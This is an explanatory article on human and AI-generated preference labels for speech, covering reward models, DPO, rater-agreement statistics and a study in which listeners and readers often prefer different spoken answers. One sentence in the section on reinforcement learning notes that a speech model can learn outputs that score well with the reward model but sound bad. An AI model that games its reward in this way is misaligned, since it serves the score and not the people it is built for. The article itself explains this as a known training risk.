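# Human and AI-generated preference labels for speech, and how they compare

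## What is a preference label for speech, and who can give one?

A preference label for speech is a record of which of two spoken responses a rater judged better. Developers of voice assistants and of text-to-speech (TTS) software, which turns text into spoken audio, collect these labels to train and rank their systems. They adopted the practice from text chatbots, where raters compare written answers. The rater can be a person who listens to the recordings or an AI model, and several large recent training sets contain only AI-generated labels.

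In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), paid raters compared two spoken answers to the request "Talk about an interesting fact about fishes." One answer gave three facts and elaborated on each, and the other gave one. A TTS program read both aloud in the same voice. Each listener had to play both clips to the end before replaying either, rate the content of each answer on a slider from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect), rate its sound on a second slider, and choose A, B or a tie. People can reasonably disagree about the longer answer. One listener marked it down because the user had asked for a single fact, while a reader who saw the same words on a screen liked it for giving more.

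Even a single listener has to weigh content, sound quality and manner of speaking. Content covers whether what is said is true, relevant and of a sensible length. Sound quality means clarity and freedom from glitches. Manner of speaking includes tone, pace, emphasis and emotion, which researchers call paralinguistic because they are carried by the voice rather than the words. These qualities often conflict. A listener in the same study, comparing two plots for a wrestling show, wrote: "B has glitch sounds. B tells a much better story though." Raters also don't fully separate the qualities when they have a slider for each. When a listener's rating of the sound rose by one standard deviation, the rating of the content rose by about 7.8 points.

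The labels *good* and *bad* may be too coarse for synthetic speech, according to *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025), since pronunciation, rhythm, emotion and similarity to the intended speaker can each go right or wrong separately. *SpeechCritic* (2026) addresses this by collecting both an overall preference and separate judgments of specific qualities. Raters hear an English utterance and two versions of it in another language, then pick an overall winner, with no ties allowed. They then compare the two versions on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts, where ties are allowed. The labels can therefore record that a rater preferred one version overall but the other for its emotion.

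### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on preference labels usually begins with a set of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response was preferred. Developers then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses a typical method, which is to copy the language model being improved, add a layer that outputs the score, and train the copy on the labelled pairs.

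The link between scores and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The exponent is −1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, as the probability that A wins. Equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference counts, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. During training, the penalty on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. When the rater chose B, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

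In the last step, the speech model produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score to keep the speech model close to a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and with enough training the speech model can learn to produce outputs that score well but sound bad.

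Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces each response's learned score with a constant times the logarithm of the response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. The model learns to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

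The mathematics of fitting a reward model is the same whether the labels come from listeners or an AI model. The fitted model approximates the choices of whichever group or model supplied the labels.

### Choices and scores

Scores on a 1–100 scale show how much a rater prefers A to B, while a choice shows only which one they prefer. A rater who scores A at 95 and B at 20 has a gap of 75 points, and one who scores them at 80 and 78 has a gap of 2, but both become "A wins" in a list of pairs. People find it easier to choose consistently than to score consistently, and *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main advantage of preference data. It adds that pairs derived from separately collected scores tend to be weaker evidence than direct comparisons. The later study with the fish question, however, recommends continuous scores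 for audio, because strength of preference is hard to recover once discarded.

Many data sets derive pairs from scores, and the choices made in the conversion affect the labels. *AudioJudge* (2025) uses SOMOS, a collection of synthetic English speech that crowd workers rated for naturalness from 1 to 5, and keeps only pairs in which the two clips' average ratings differ by more than one point, which leaves 593 pairs. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the close calls, so the test is easier for an AI rater than actual use would be.

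*WavAlign* (2026) shows a less obvious decision: how much weight to give content relative to delivery. The system produces eight spoken responses to each prompt, and a judge scores each response from 1 to 5 for content and again for acoustic delivery. The two scores are combined in a weighted sum, and a pair enters the data only if its sums differ by more than a set margin. If one response scores 5 for content and 2 for delivery, and another scores 3 and 4, the first wins by 4.1 to 3.3 when content has 70% of the weight but loses by 2.9 to 3.7 when content has 30%. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weight decides how to resolve conflicts between content and delivery for every pair in the data set.

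### Labels that no person gave

A synthetic label is a preference label that comes from an AI rater, an automatic metric or a construction rule instead of a person. An AI rater is a model asked to score or compare responses as a human rater would. How useful a synthetic label can be depends first on its source's input, which varies greatly from source to source.

An audio-language model takes sound and text as input and answers in language, so a developer can give it two clips and ask which is better. *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave such models the target text and two recordings, and asked for scores from 1 to 10 based on intonation, pacing, articulation and overall naturalness. In principle, these models have access to everything a listener hears, but they may not use it. On 1,000 pairs where the human annotators had agreed fully, the best general-purpose model tested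 chose the more natural recording 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

A text model can rate speech only through a transcript. In *Align-SLM* (2024), speech recognition software transcribes several spoken continuations of a prompt, and a text model evaluates the transcripts. This works for relevance and coherence, but a bored voice and an eager one give the same transcript, and any recognition error carries into the label. A transcript can preserve timing if it records when each word began and ended. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) built more than 150,000 pairs from timestamped transcripts of real conversations with a voice model. A text model flagged replies that were unhelpful, false or unsafe, and also those that cut the user off or came too late. It could not always judge the timestamps reliably, so the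 researchers added ordinary code to detect the timing problems. The text model was also asked to rate tone, but could judge it only from the words.

Automatic metrics are narrower still. Word error rate (WER) compares a speech recognizer's transcript of the generated speech with the text that the system was supposed to speak, counting words inserted, dropped or replaced. It catches a mispronounced name if the recognizer gets the name wrong, but it doesn't measure flat delivery. A predicted listener score comes from a model trained to predict the average score that people would give a recording. The model does use the sound, but a clear recording of a wrong answer can still score highly. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) combines both kinds of metric with a measure of likeness to the target speaker, and each covers some of what the others miss. A metric can be turned into a preference label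 by choosing the recording with the better value. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their 1,000 pairs. Lower WER picked the more natural recording 57.9% of the time, and UTMOS, a widely used predictor of listener scores, did so 53.7% of the time. Likeness to the speaker did so 44.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. It was designed to measure something else, and it is a poor substitute for a listener's judgment of naturalness.

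Emotion can be judged in a similar way. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) labels its 165,700 pairs partly by comparing a numerical representation of the emotion in each synthetic reply with that of the real human reply in the same telephone conversation. The closer match is labelled as preferred, which assumes that the emotion in the human reply was appropriate.

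The last kind of label needs no rater, because the developer builds each pair so that one side should be worse. *SDiaReward* (2026) treats the original recording of a speaker's turn as the winner and a synthetic version as the loser. Other researchers generate a sentence twice, once in the requested emotion and once in a different one, and reject the second version. These labels don't depend on how the individual pair sounds, so they will be wrong when the original is dull and the synthetic version is lively. A reward model trained on pairs of original and synthetic speech may also learn to recognise traces of the synthesis software. Those traces separate winners from losers in the training data but are of little use for comparing two synthetic voices of different quality.

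Recent pipelines combine these sources. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) first uses a construction rule that labels a stronger "teacher" system's speech the winner and the "student" system's speech the loser. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the expressiveness of the two recordings to check the label. This check can remove pairs that the rule mislabeled, provided that Gemini's judgments match a listener's.

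### Reading text data aloud

A developer can build a speech data set more cheaply by reusing text preference data, which already exist in quantity. The developer converts the written answers to speech with TTS and keeps the old labels. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly describe this as the standard way to generate preference data for speech. Even when the labels came from people, those people read the answers and did not hear them.

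Applying text preference labels to synthesized speech assumes that the answer that reads better also sounds better. Wu and colleagues point out that text preference data often favour features suited to a page, such as long responses, bullet lists, code and formatting that can't be spoken. Listeners can't skip a stray heading as easily as readers can. The labels also predate the recording, so they cannot reflect a mangled name or odd stress introduced by the TTS software. In a controlled test by Broukhim and colleagues, listeners and readers often preferred different answers.

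Some developers address part of the problem by changing the text rater's criteria. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) scores candidate answers partly on whether they are natural spoken Japanese. The pipeline discards any prompt whose best candidate scores below 90, and accepts a loser only if its score is less than two-thirds of the winner's, so a loser paired with a winner at 90 must score below 60. This selects pairs with wide score gaps and favors wording suited to speech, but the audio is still synthesized only after the labels are fixed.

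### How much of this work uses human labels?

The best available count of papers that apply preference learning to audio comes from a systematic review by Broukhim and colleagues, published in November 2025. They screened 521 papers and found 30 such papers, just under 6%. Half of the 30, mostly older papers, are about emotion recognition, and nine are about generated audio.

Seven of the 30 got their preferences by having people compare clips directly, and three by having people mark changes as a recording went on. Eleven started from independent ratings or annotations. Two used comparisons between text responses to audio input, four built synthetic pairs, and three used no preference data.

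Of the eleven works from 2021 onwards that train a model by reinforcement learning or a related method, four rely on synthetic labels, two on a mixture of human and synthetic labels, two on human labels alone, and three on automatic metrics with no preference labels. Of the two that use only human labels, one cleans up noisy speech and the other generates sounds from written descriptions, so neither produces a system that talks.

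The 6% is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. One reviewer screened the papers, and only the most-cited fifth of each year's preprints qualified. The search terms required "audio", "music" or "acoustic", because trials with "speech" and "spoken" had returned too many irrelevant results. The search also ended in March 2025, before most of the data sets described above appeared.

### The price of listening

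AI raters are attractive mostly because they save time, since people can't skim a recording. In the study with the fish question, an audio comparison took 136 seconds on average and a text comparison took 79. At the advertised pay of $12 an hour, each judgement would cost about 45 cents for audio and 26 cents for text.

Other projects report similar costs. Zhang and colleagues employed 69 annotators for two months to label 99,000 pairs, with an average of 2.49 judgements per pair. They estimated the market value of the work at about $70,000, or roughly 28 cents per judgement. Annotators of Chinese, Japanese and English speech for *SpeechLLM-as-Judges* (2025) received 83 cents per comparison. More detailed work takes longer. Annotators for *QualiSpeech* (2025) also wrote descriptions of what they heard, and each recording took about six minutes and cost roughly 80 cents.

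At 136 seconds per judgment, having people label 150,000 pairs once would take almost 5,700 hours and cost about $68,000, before fees and rejected work. A second judgment of each pair would double the cost. Human labeling is even less practical during reinforcement learning, because the speech model keeps producing new recordings that need scores before training can continue. Wu and colleagues call human listening at that point "intractable at scale".

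## How is agreement between raters measured?

AI labels can replace a listener's labels only if the two agree. Researchers often report agreement as a single percentage, which is hard to interpret alone because it can depend on how obviously the recordings differ. *REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained an AI rater to compare recordings of Chinese speech. The rater picked the recording that people preferred in 84% of pairs on a test with fairly obvious differences, such as incomplete pronunciation or unstable sound. It did so in only 65% of pairs on another test, where the recordings came from four strong recent text-to-speech systems and differed mostly in pauses and word stress.

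Difficulty has the same effect within a single data set. The VoiceMOS Challenge is a competition to predict listeners' ratings of speech. In one track of the 2026 edition, about eight listeners compared two cleaned-up versions of a noisy recording on a scale from −3 to +3. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competing systems predicted the preferred version more often when the listeners' average was further from zero. Researchers can therefore raise the percentage of agreement by leaving out close calls. Song and colleagues did this to some extent even in their harder test, where ten people judged each pair and the researchers kept only pairs with a majority of at least seven to three.

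Agreement also depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose listeners prefer one clip in 70 of 100 pairs and call the other 30 ties, and an AI rater that has to name a winner agrees with them on 56 of the 70. Its agreement is 80% if the researcher drops the ties, 56% if ties count as misses and 71% if each tie earns half a point. Song and colleagues' results include what looks like an extreme case. They tested a simple rule that prefers the recording a speech recognizer transcribed with fewer wrong characters. The rule matched people's choices in only 6.8% of the harder pairs, while random guessing would match 50%. The recognizer got only about 1.3% of the characters in these recordings wrong, so most pairs probably had equal error counts and the rule named no winner.

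Raters can also agree by chance. Two raters who choose at random between two clips agree half the time, or a third of the time if they can also choose a tie and all three options are equally likely. If each rater chooses clip A in 80% of pairs, perhaps because A always comes from the better system, chance alone would make them agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The percentage also depends on how many people contributed to the human label. Suppose that for every pair, 70% of people prefer the same answer. Two people picked at random then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one person agrees with the majority of nine others 66% of the time and with the majority of a very large panel 70% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues list published agreement rates for single raters of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for chatbot answers judged on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60%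 for music. They warn that these figures are not directly comparable and do not show how agreement would grow with more raters.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement between two raters for luck. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

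Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two raters who agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of 0.5 if each picks A half the time. If each picks A 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, so their kappa is only 0.22.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and it allows for gaps where a rater skipped an item. It compares the disagreement observed within items, D_o, with the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled across all items, D_e:

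α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For labels with no order, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores, the usual measure is the squared difference, so a gap of 20 points counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 2. If the average squared difference is 600 between two ratings of the same clip and 900 between two ratings drawn from anywhere in the data, alpha is 1 − 600/900, or 0.33.

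Measured agreement can depend heavily on which form of the ratings is used. For the listeners in Broukhim and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.315 on the 1–100 scores, 0.157 on the choices treated as an ordered scale with ties in the middle, and 0.010 on the raw choices of A, B or tie. The last figure is so low largely because different people heard the two answers in different orders, so two people who liked the same answer could record opposite letters.

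### The intraclass correlation

For scores, the statistic that Broukhim and colleagues rely on most is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from the items rated. Ratings on a 1–100 scale vary for several reasons. Some clips are better than others (stimulus variance), and some people give higher scores across the board (rater variance). The rest is residual variance, which includes personal taste for particular answers as well as plain inconsistency. The ICC for a single rater is

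ICC(2,1) = stimulus variance / (stimulus variance + rater variance + residual variance).

Averaging over k raters leaves the stimulus variance as it is and divides the other two terms by k:

ICC(2,k) = stimulus variance / (stimulus variance + (rater variance + residual variance) / k).

The 2 refers to a statistical model that treats the raters as a random sample from a larger population, so the result should apply to other raters of the same kind. Broukhim and colleagues give the variances for a subset of 30 prompts:

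| | Stimulus | Rater | Residual | ICC, one rater | ICC, nine raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 108.6 | 163.5 | 356.8 | 0.173 | 0.65 |
| Readers | 59.4 | 170.9 | 470.2 | 0.085 | 0.45 |

For one listener, the ICC is 108.6 / (108.6 + 163.5 + 356.8) = 0.173, so about 17% of the variation in listeners' scores comes from the clips and the rest from the listeners and noise. Averaging scores from nine listeners divides the sum of the last two terms by nine, from 520.3 to 57.8, which raises the ICC to 108.6 / 166.4, or 0.65. The study's figure is 0.657 because it averaged slightly more than nine ratings per clip. On the full set of 100 prompts, the single-rater ICCs are higher, at 0.312 for listeners and 0.241 for readers.

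Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest the bands that most papers use. An ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent. By the same formula, five listeners would be enough to reach "moderate" on the 30 prompts in the table, but it would take eleven readers. Koo and Li apply the bands to the 95% confidence interval rather than the estimate, which many papers don't do. The panel of listeners for all 100 prompts had an ICC of 0.806, with an interval from 0.732 to 0.848. Koo and Li's rule rates this "moderate to good", a little weaker than the "good" in the study's abstract.

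A low ICC can mean that raters disagree, but Koo and Li point out that it can also mean the items were too similar. In one follow-up experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, listeners also heard the earlier conversation, with one voice reading both sides. The rater and residual variances were both lower than in the table, so these listeners' scores were closer together in absolute terms. But the stimulus variance was only 11.9, and the ICC fell to 0.032. Ten of the 22 listeners had hardly moved the slider from clip to clip.

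Another version of the ICC leaves rater variance out of the denominator. It measures consistency, or whether raters separate the items in the same way, even if some are harsher than others. For one listener in the table, it would be 0.23. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain how to choose between versions when each rater sees only some of the items. Broukhim and colleagues' study has this design, since each person judged 20 of the 100 prompts. A clip in that study could get a high average because its listeners happened to be generous, so rater variance is a source of error when comparing clips from different prompts. It largely cancels within a pair, because the same people score both answers.

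### Correlation and error

Comparisons between AI and human scores more often use correlation. Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order matters. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference between the two scores, ignoring which is higher.

Suppose listeners give four clips average scores of 40, 55, 60 and 75, and an AI rater gives them 50, 65, 70 and 85. Both correlations are exactly 1, and the AI rater picks the same winner as the listeners in every pair. But it scores every clip ten points too high, so its MAE is 10. This error doesn't matter for building preference pairs, but it does matter if a developer keeps only clips that score at least 70, because one clip would pass using the listeners' scores and two would pass using the AI rater's.

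The ICC also reveals the offset if the AI rater and the listeners' average are treated as two raters. The consistency version is then 1 and the agreement version is 0.81. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both because a gap between them indicates a systematic bias.

MAE can mislead in the opposite direction. An AI rater that gave all four clips 57.5 would also have an MAE of 10, but it couldn't pick a winner in any pair. Low error is easy to achieve when human scores are close together, as averages over several people tend to be.

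An AI rater that scored the clips 50, 52, 53 and 90 would have a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of only 0.84, because its scores are in the right order but aren't spaced correctly. *MOS-Bench* (2024), a collection of tests for models that predict speech quality ratings, uses Spearman because people who evaluate speech systems usually care about how the systems rank.

### Clips, pairs and systems

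Researchers can compare an AI rater with human listeners at three levels. Clip-level agreement measures how closely their scores for single recordings match, usually by correlation or mean absolute error. Pair-level agreement measures how often they choose the same winner in a pair. System-level agreement measures how similarly they rank speech systems, based on each system's average score or win rate over many recordings.

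Researchers measure agreement at different levels for practical reasons. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) used system-level Spearman correlation as its main measure because people evaluate audio generators mostly to rank them. *MOS-Bench* measures agreement at the clip level because noise varies between recordings and many noisy recordings don't belong to a "system" in any useful sense. Preference training depends on pair-level agreement because a reward model learns from the winner of each pair.

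Good clip-level agreement does not guarantee good pair-level agreement. The reason is arithmetic, and four invented scores are enough to show it. Suppose chatbots handle one prompt well and another badly, and each prompt has two answers:

| | Listeners | AI rater |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 80 | 84 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 84 | 80 |
| Prompt 2, answer A | 40 | 44 |
| Prompt 2, answer B | 44 | 40 |

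The Pearson correlation is 0.98, the ICC(2,1) between the two columns is 0.985, and the MAE is only 4 points, but the AI rater picks the wrong winner both times. Nearly all of the variation is between prompts, and knowing that prompt 2 got worse answers doesn't help anyone choose between those answers. The Spearman correlation is lower here, at 0.6, but with many prompts of widely varying difficulty it too would approach 1. The stimulus variance in Broukhim and colleagues' ICC also combines differences between prompts with differences between the two answers to a prompt, so a high ICC there doesn't by itself show that people agree on winners.

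Results from the 2026 VoiceMOS Challenge fit this reasoning. The best predictions for single recordings had a Spearman correlation of 0.779 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.487 for the best predictions for comparisons. Every comparison was between two versions of the same source recording, so the ability to tell a badly damaged source from a cleaner one helps a model predict ratings of single recordings but not comparisons. Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation. The comparisons also came from a separate listening test with its own scale, which may have made them harder to predict.

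### A right ranking from poor labels

System-level agreement has the opposite problem, because it can look excellent when many individual labels are wrong. Suppose listeners favor system A over system B in 60% of pairs, and an AI rater gives the same label as the listeners 70% of the time. Suppose also that its errors are random, so it is equally likely to be wrong whichever system the listeners chose. It will then favor A in

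0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

of pairs. The first term covers pairs where listeners chose A and the AI rater was right, and the second covers pairs where they chose B and it was wrong. The AI rater understates A's lead, but A is still ahead. With 100 pairs, sampling luck will sometimes hide a lead that small, and the AI rater gets the order right about 79% of the time (counting an even split as half right). With 1,000 pairs it does so about 99% of the time, even though 300 of the 1,000 labels are still wrong.

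This holds only if the errors are random. Suppose the AI rater also leans towards B, perhaps because B's voice is louder, and this lowers A's share by six percentage points, from 54% to 48%. The ranking reverses, and the chance of getting the right order now falls as more data is added, from about 34% with 100 pairs to 10% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000.

In Song and colleagues' harder test, weak labels still produced a good ranking. The AI rater matched people on only 65% of the pairs but put all four TTS systems in the right order, and its win rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with those from human labels. Its win rates were closer to 50% than the human ones, much as we would expect from random errors. They were 14.6 points too low for one system and 13.4 points too high for another. However, ranking only four systems is an easy test, since a random order would be right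 one time in 24.

*AudioJudge* offers a larger example, with 13 voice systems and 508 human judgments. Its best method combined three differently prompted judgments from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the resulting ranking of systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking. *AudioJudge* still concludes that AI raters are not yet good enough to judge every aspect of single recordings. In another test, GPT-4o-Audio tended to choose the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equal, but its ranking of systems still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking. *AudioJudge* explains that the bias mostly affected close pairs and didn't favor any particular system. If one system had given longer answers than the others, the bias would have raised its rank.

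### The human ceiling

No rater can match every label when the people who made the labels disagree, so a fair test compares the AI rater's agreement with people to one person's agreement with the others. A researcher can hold out one person at a time, measure how often that person picks the same winner as the rest of the panel, and then measure the AI rater against the same panels, without the held-out person. The average for the held-out people is often called the human ceiling.

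*AudioJudge* estimated the ceiling on agreement by giving two new annotators the same instructions as the AI raters. The annotators matched the existing labels on 69.5% to 83.0% of items, depending on the task, and on 71.0% of the SOMOS naturalness pairs. GPT-4o-Audio also scored 71.0% on those pairs with the prompting method that worked best across tasks, which equals the human result. With two annotators and a sample of 200 pairs, the estimated ceiling could easily be off by several points.

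"Ceiling" is also misleading because a model can exceed it. MOSANET+, a model trained on listeners' ratings, scored 85.0% on the same SOMOS task. The SOMOS labels come from averages over several raters, and a model trained to predict averages can match them more closely than one person judging by their own tastes, even if it doesn't judge speech better than people do. In the earlier example, where seven people in ten prefer the same answer, two people agree with each other 58% of the time, but an AI rater that always picked the popular answer would agree with a person 70% of the time.

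When the comparison uses scores, the ICC also gives a rough upper limit on how closely a rater can correlate with a panel's average. That average contains noise, so in classical test theory, even a rater who knew exactly how the average listener felt about each clip would have a correlation with it of only about the square root of the panel's ICC. For the nine listeners in the table, the limit is √0.65, or about 0.81.

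The ceiling also depends on whether scores are compared for single recordings or whole systems. *MOSNet* (2019), which introduced an early neural network for predicting speech ratings, also tested the consistency of its human ratings, with about four per recording. Over 1,000 repetitions, it compared average scores from a subset of the ratings with averages from all of them. The Pearson correlation was 0.805 for single recordings and 0.994 for whole systems. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the subset was part of the full set. Still, an AI rater with a correlation of 0.8 would be near the human level for recordings and far below it for systems.

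Broukhim and colleagues made a similar check at the pair level. They randomly split the raters of 30 prompts into two halves, 400 times, and compared the winners each half chose. The two halves chose the same winner on 56% of prompts for listeners and 54% for readers. The uncertainty is large with so few prompts (43% to 70% for listeners), but an AI rater that matched half of the listeners 56% of the time would be doing as well as the other half.

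At that level, human agreement is a weak standard, because random guessing would pick the same winner 50% of the time. Formal tests for replacing human raters have the same limitation, whether they compare the AI rater with each person, as *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does, or with a whole panel. *AltRA-Test* (2026) warns that when people hardly agree, passing such a test doesn't show that the labels contain a useful signal.

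## Do people who listen prefer the same answers as people who read?

Broukhim and colleagues tested this question most directly, because they kept the words the same and changed only the medium. They took their material from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people and 21 chatbots. They drew 100 prompts from conversations on everyday topics, excluding those meant to be controversial, and took two competing answers to each. In a quarter of the pairs, one answer was at least 449 characters longer than the other, or roughly half a minute of speech. They used the TTS program Kokoro to record all 200 answers in one neutral female voice, checked every recording by hand, and replaced those with poor sound.

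The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and randomly assigned half to listen and half to read. Twelve failed an attention check that paired a sensible answer with a nonsensical one, which left 46 listeners and 48 readers. Each person judged answers to 20 prompts, so about nine listeners and nine readers scored each answer. Both groups read the prompt and any earlier conversation on screen, then heard or read the two answers one after the other. The researchers balanced the order of the answers across raters. They also hid the numbers on the 1–100 sliders so that raters wouldn't keep choosing a favourite score.

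### Are listeners less consistent than readers?

Listeners were about as consistent with one another as readers were. The single-rater ICCs from the last section (0.312 for listeners and 0.241 for readers) are not significantly different, and neither are the ICCs for panels of about nine raters (0.806 and 0.738). The paper also gives slightly higher estimates for the panels, 0.821 and 0.788, which lead to the same conclusion.

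A single rater is therefore unreliable, whether listening or reading. By the lower set of estimates, it would take seven listeners or ten readers to reach an ICC of 0.75, the bottom of the range that Koo and Li call "good".

A full session took listeners 47 minutes and readers 27. Both groups found the task about equally difficult, with listeners rating it 2.50 out of 5 and readers 2.45. Both groups got faster as they went along, and their scores didn't drift.

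### How the two groups scored

When listeners declared a winner rather than a tie, the gap between their scores for the two answers averaged 27.9 points (median 20). For readers, the gap averaged 41.7 points (median 34). If we pick one declared preference at random from each group, the reader's gap is larger about 65% of the time. Broukhim and colleagues describe this as a narrower "decision threshold" in audio, but they measured the typical gap when people declared a winner, not the smallest gap that would make someone declare one.

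Listeners' gaps were smaller than readers' partly because of how people used the slider. Listeners scored answers about six points higher overall, which left them less room at the top of the scale. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers divided each gap by the spread of that rater's scores. This adjustment raised listeners' gaps from about 60% to 78% of the size of readers' gaps.

The difference matters to anyone who uses a fixed cut-off to turn scores into preference pairs. Keeping only pairs with scores at least 25 points apart would discard more than half of the preferences that listeners declared, but fewer than half of those that readers declared.

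Longer answers scored higher in both groups. For each standard deviation of extra length, scores rose by 4.92 points among readers and 3.52 among listeners. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that listening reduces length bias, the tendency to reward an answer for being long, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two increases has a p-value of 0.045 and a 95% interval of 0.03 to 3.02 points. When the researchers later tried other voices on 30 of the prompts, the increase among listeners ranged from 1.83 to 6.68 points depending on the voice, and the highest exceeded the readers' 5.32 on the same prompts.

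Order affected listeners and readers about equally. The second answer scored around 2.6 points higher than the first. Balancing the order mostly cancels this effect out in the panel averages, but the effect can still decide one person's choice between two close answers. Listeners seem to have felt the problem, since they replayed the first clip after hearing the second in 214 of 920 comparisons.

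Broukhim and colleagues also compared each group's scores with those given at the time by the people who had the original conversations. In the main analysis, listeners' average score was within 1.15 points of the original users' average, while readers' was 8 points too low, so they suggest that listeners may be better stand-ins for real users. In an appendix, they report the opposite, with readers' scores close to the original users' and listeners' too high. Neither result is strong evidence until someone resolves this conflict. Even a matching average wouldn't show that a group prefers the same answers as the original users.

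### The same winner on 53 of 100 prompts

For each prompt, the researchers averaged the scores within each group and noted which answer scored higher. Listeners and readers favored the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, when chance would give about 50. The paper's abstract describes this as "near-chance cross-modality agreement" ("modality" here means the medium). Taken at face value, this would make a reader's label nearly useless for speech.

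Listeners and readers agreed on 53% of prompts, but two groups of listeners might not have agreed much more often. In the split-half check described in the last section, random halves of the same group agreed on about 54% to 56% of prompts. Everyone in a group used the same medium, so only personal taste and chance can explain why the halves disagreed so often.

The check slightly understates how often two full panels of nine with the same tastes would agree, because each half had only four or five raters and smaller panels have noisier averages. A standard correction for panel size (the Spearman–Brown formula) suggests they would agree on roughly 58% to 61% of prompts, more than the 53% found. But if the true rate were 60%, a study of 100 prompts would still find 53 or fewer matches about one time in ten. So the 53% is compatible with either a real effect of the medium or none.

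The panels' ICC of around 0.8 is compatible with such unstable winners, because much of that figure can come from differences between prompts. Many of the pairs were also close. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only prompts where both groups had a clear favourite, though fewer prompts qualified. Noise would produce this pattern because it mostly reverses close contests, but so would a modest effect of the medium.

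A second full panel of listeners scoring the same 100 prompts would give a direct comparison. At the study's pay rate, 46 more sessions would cost only about $435 before fees.

### Better evidence that the medium matters

Another test in the study uses the full scores instead of only the winners. For each judgment, the researchers subtracted one answer's score from the other's, always in the same order for a given prompt, and fitted two statistical models to the differences.

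In the first model, switching from audio to text shifts one answer's lead over the other by the same amount on every prompt. The estimated shift was 1.71 points, indistinguishable from zero. The second model, which allows a different shift for each prompt, fitted the data much better (chi-squared = 22.1, with two extra parameters). If the effect of the medium didn't vary by prompt, an improvement this large would turn up about once in 60,000 studies. The shifts had a standard deviation of 12.9 points, so on roughly a third of the prompts, changing the medium moved that lead by more than about 13 points in one direction or the other.

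This is good evidence that reading and listening produce different preferences on particular prompts. It doesn't show on how many prompts the preferred answer changed, because a shift of 13 points reverses a lead of 5 points but not a lead of 40.

The second model can also fit better when listeners and readers prefer the same answers but readers prefer them more strongly. Suppose listeners prefer answer A by 20 points on one prompt and answer B by 20 points on another, while readers prefer the same answers by 30 points. The shift toward A is then +10 on the first prompt and −10 on the second, so the second model will fit better. Readers did have larger gaps in general, so this probably explains some of the result. The test alone can't distinguish this from real reversals, but looking at individual prompts helps.

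Broukhim and colleagues ranked all 100 prompts by how far the two groups' preferences diverged. At the top is the request for an interesting fact about fishes:

| | Three facts | One fact |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' average score | 82.2 | 47.8 |
| Listeners' average score | 58.2 | 90.7 |

On the fish question, readers preferred the longer answer by 34 points and listeners preferred the shorter one by 32, so the two groups were 67 points apart. If the differences between readers and listeners were all random, the largest of 100 would typically be around 37 points, based on the residual variances in the last section's table. The reversal on the fish question is therefore almost certainly real, and stretching can't explain it.

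Another prompt near the top reads "I may look for something a little lighter to watch." Both chatbots made a sensible recommendation, but one then added an invented continuation of the dialogue. Readers noticed the stray text, and one called it "extra junk", but they still gave that answer 68.4 on average and the clean one 66.4. Listeners couldn't skip the stray text, and one wrote that the answer "just went off the rails". They gave it 33.7 and the clean one 75.2.

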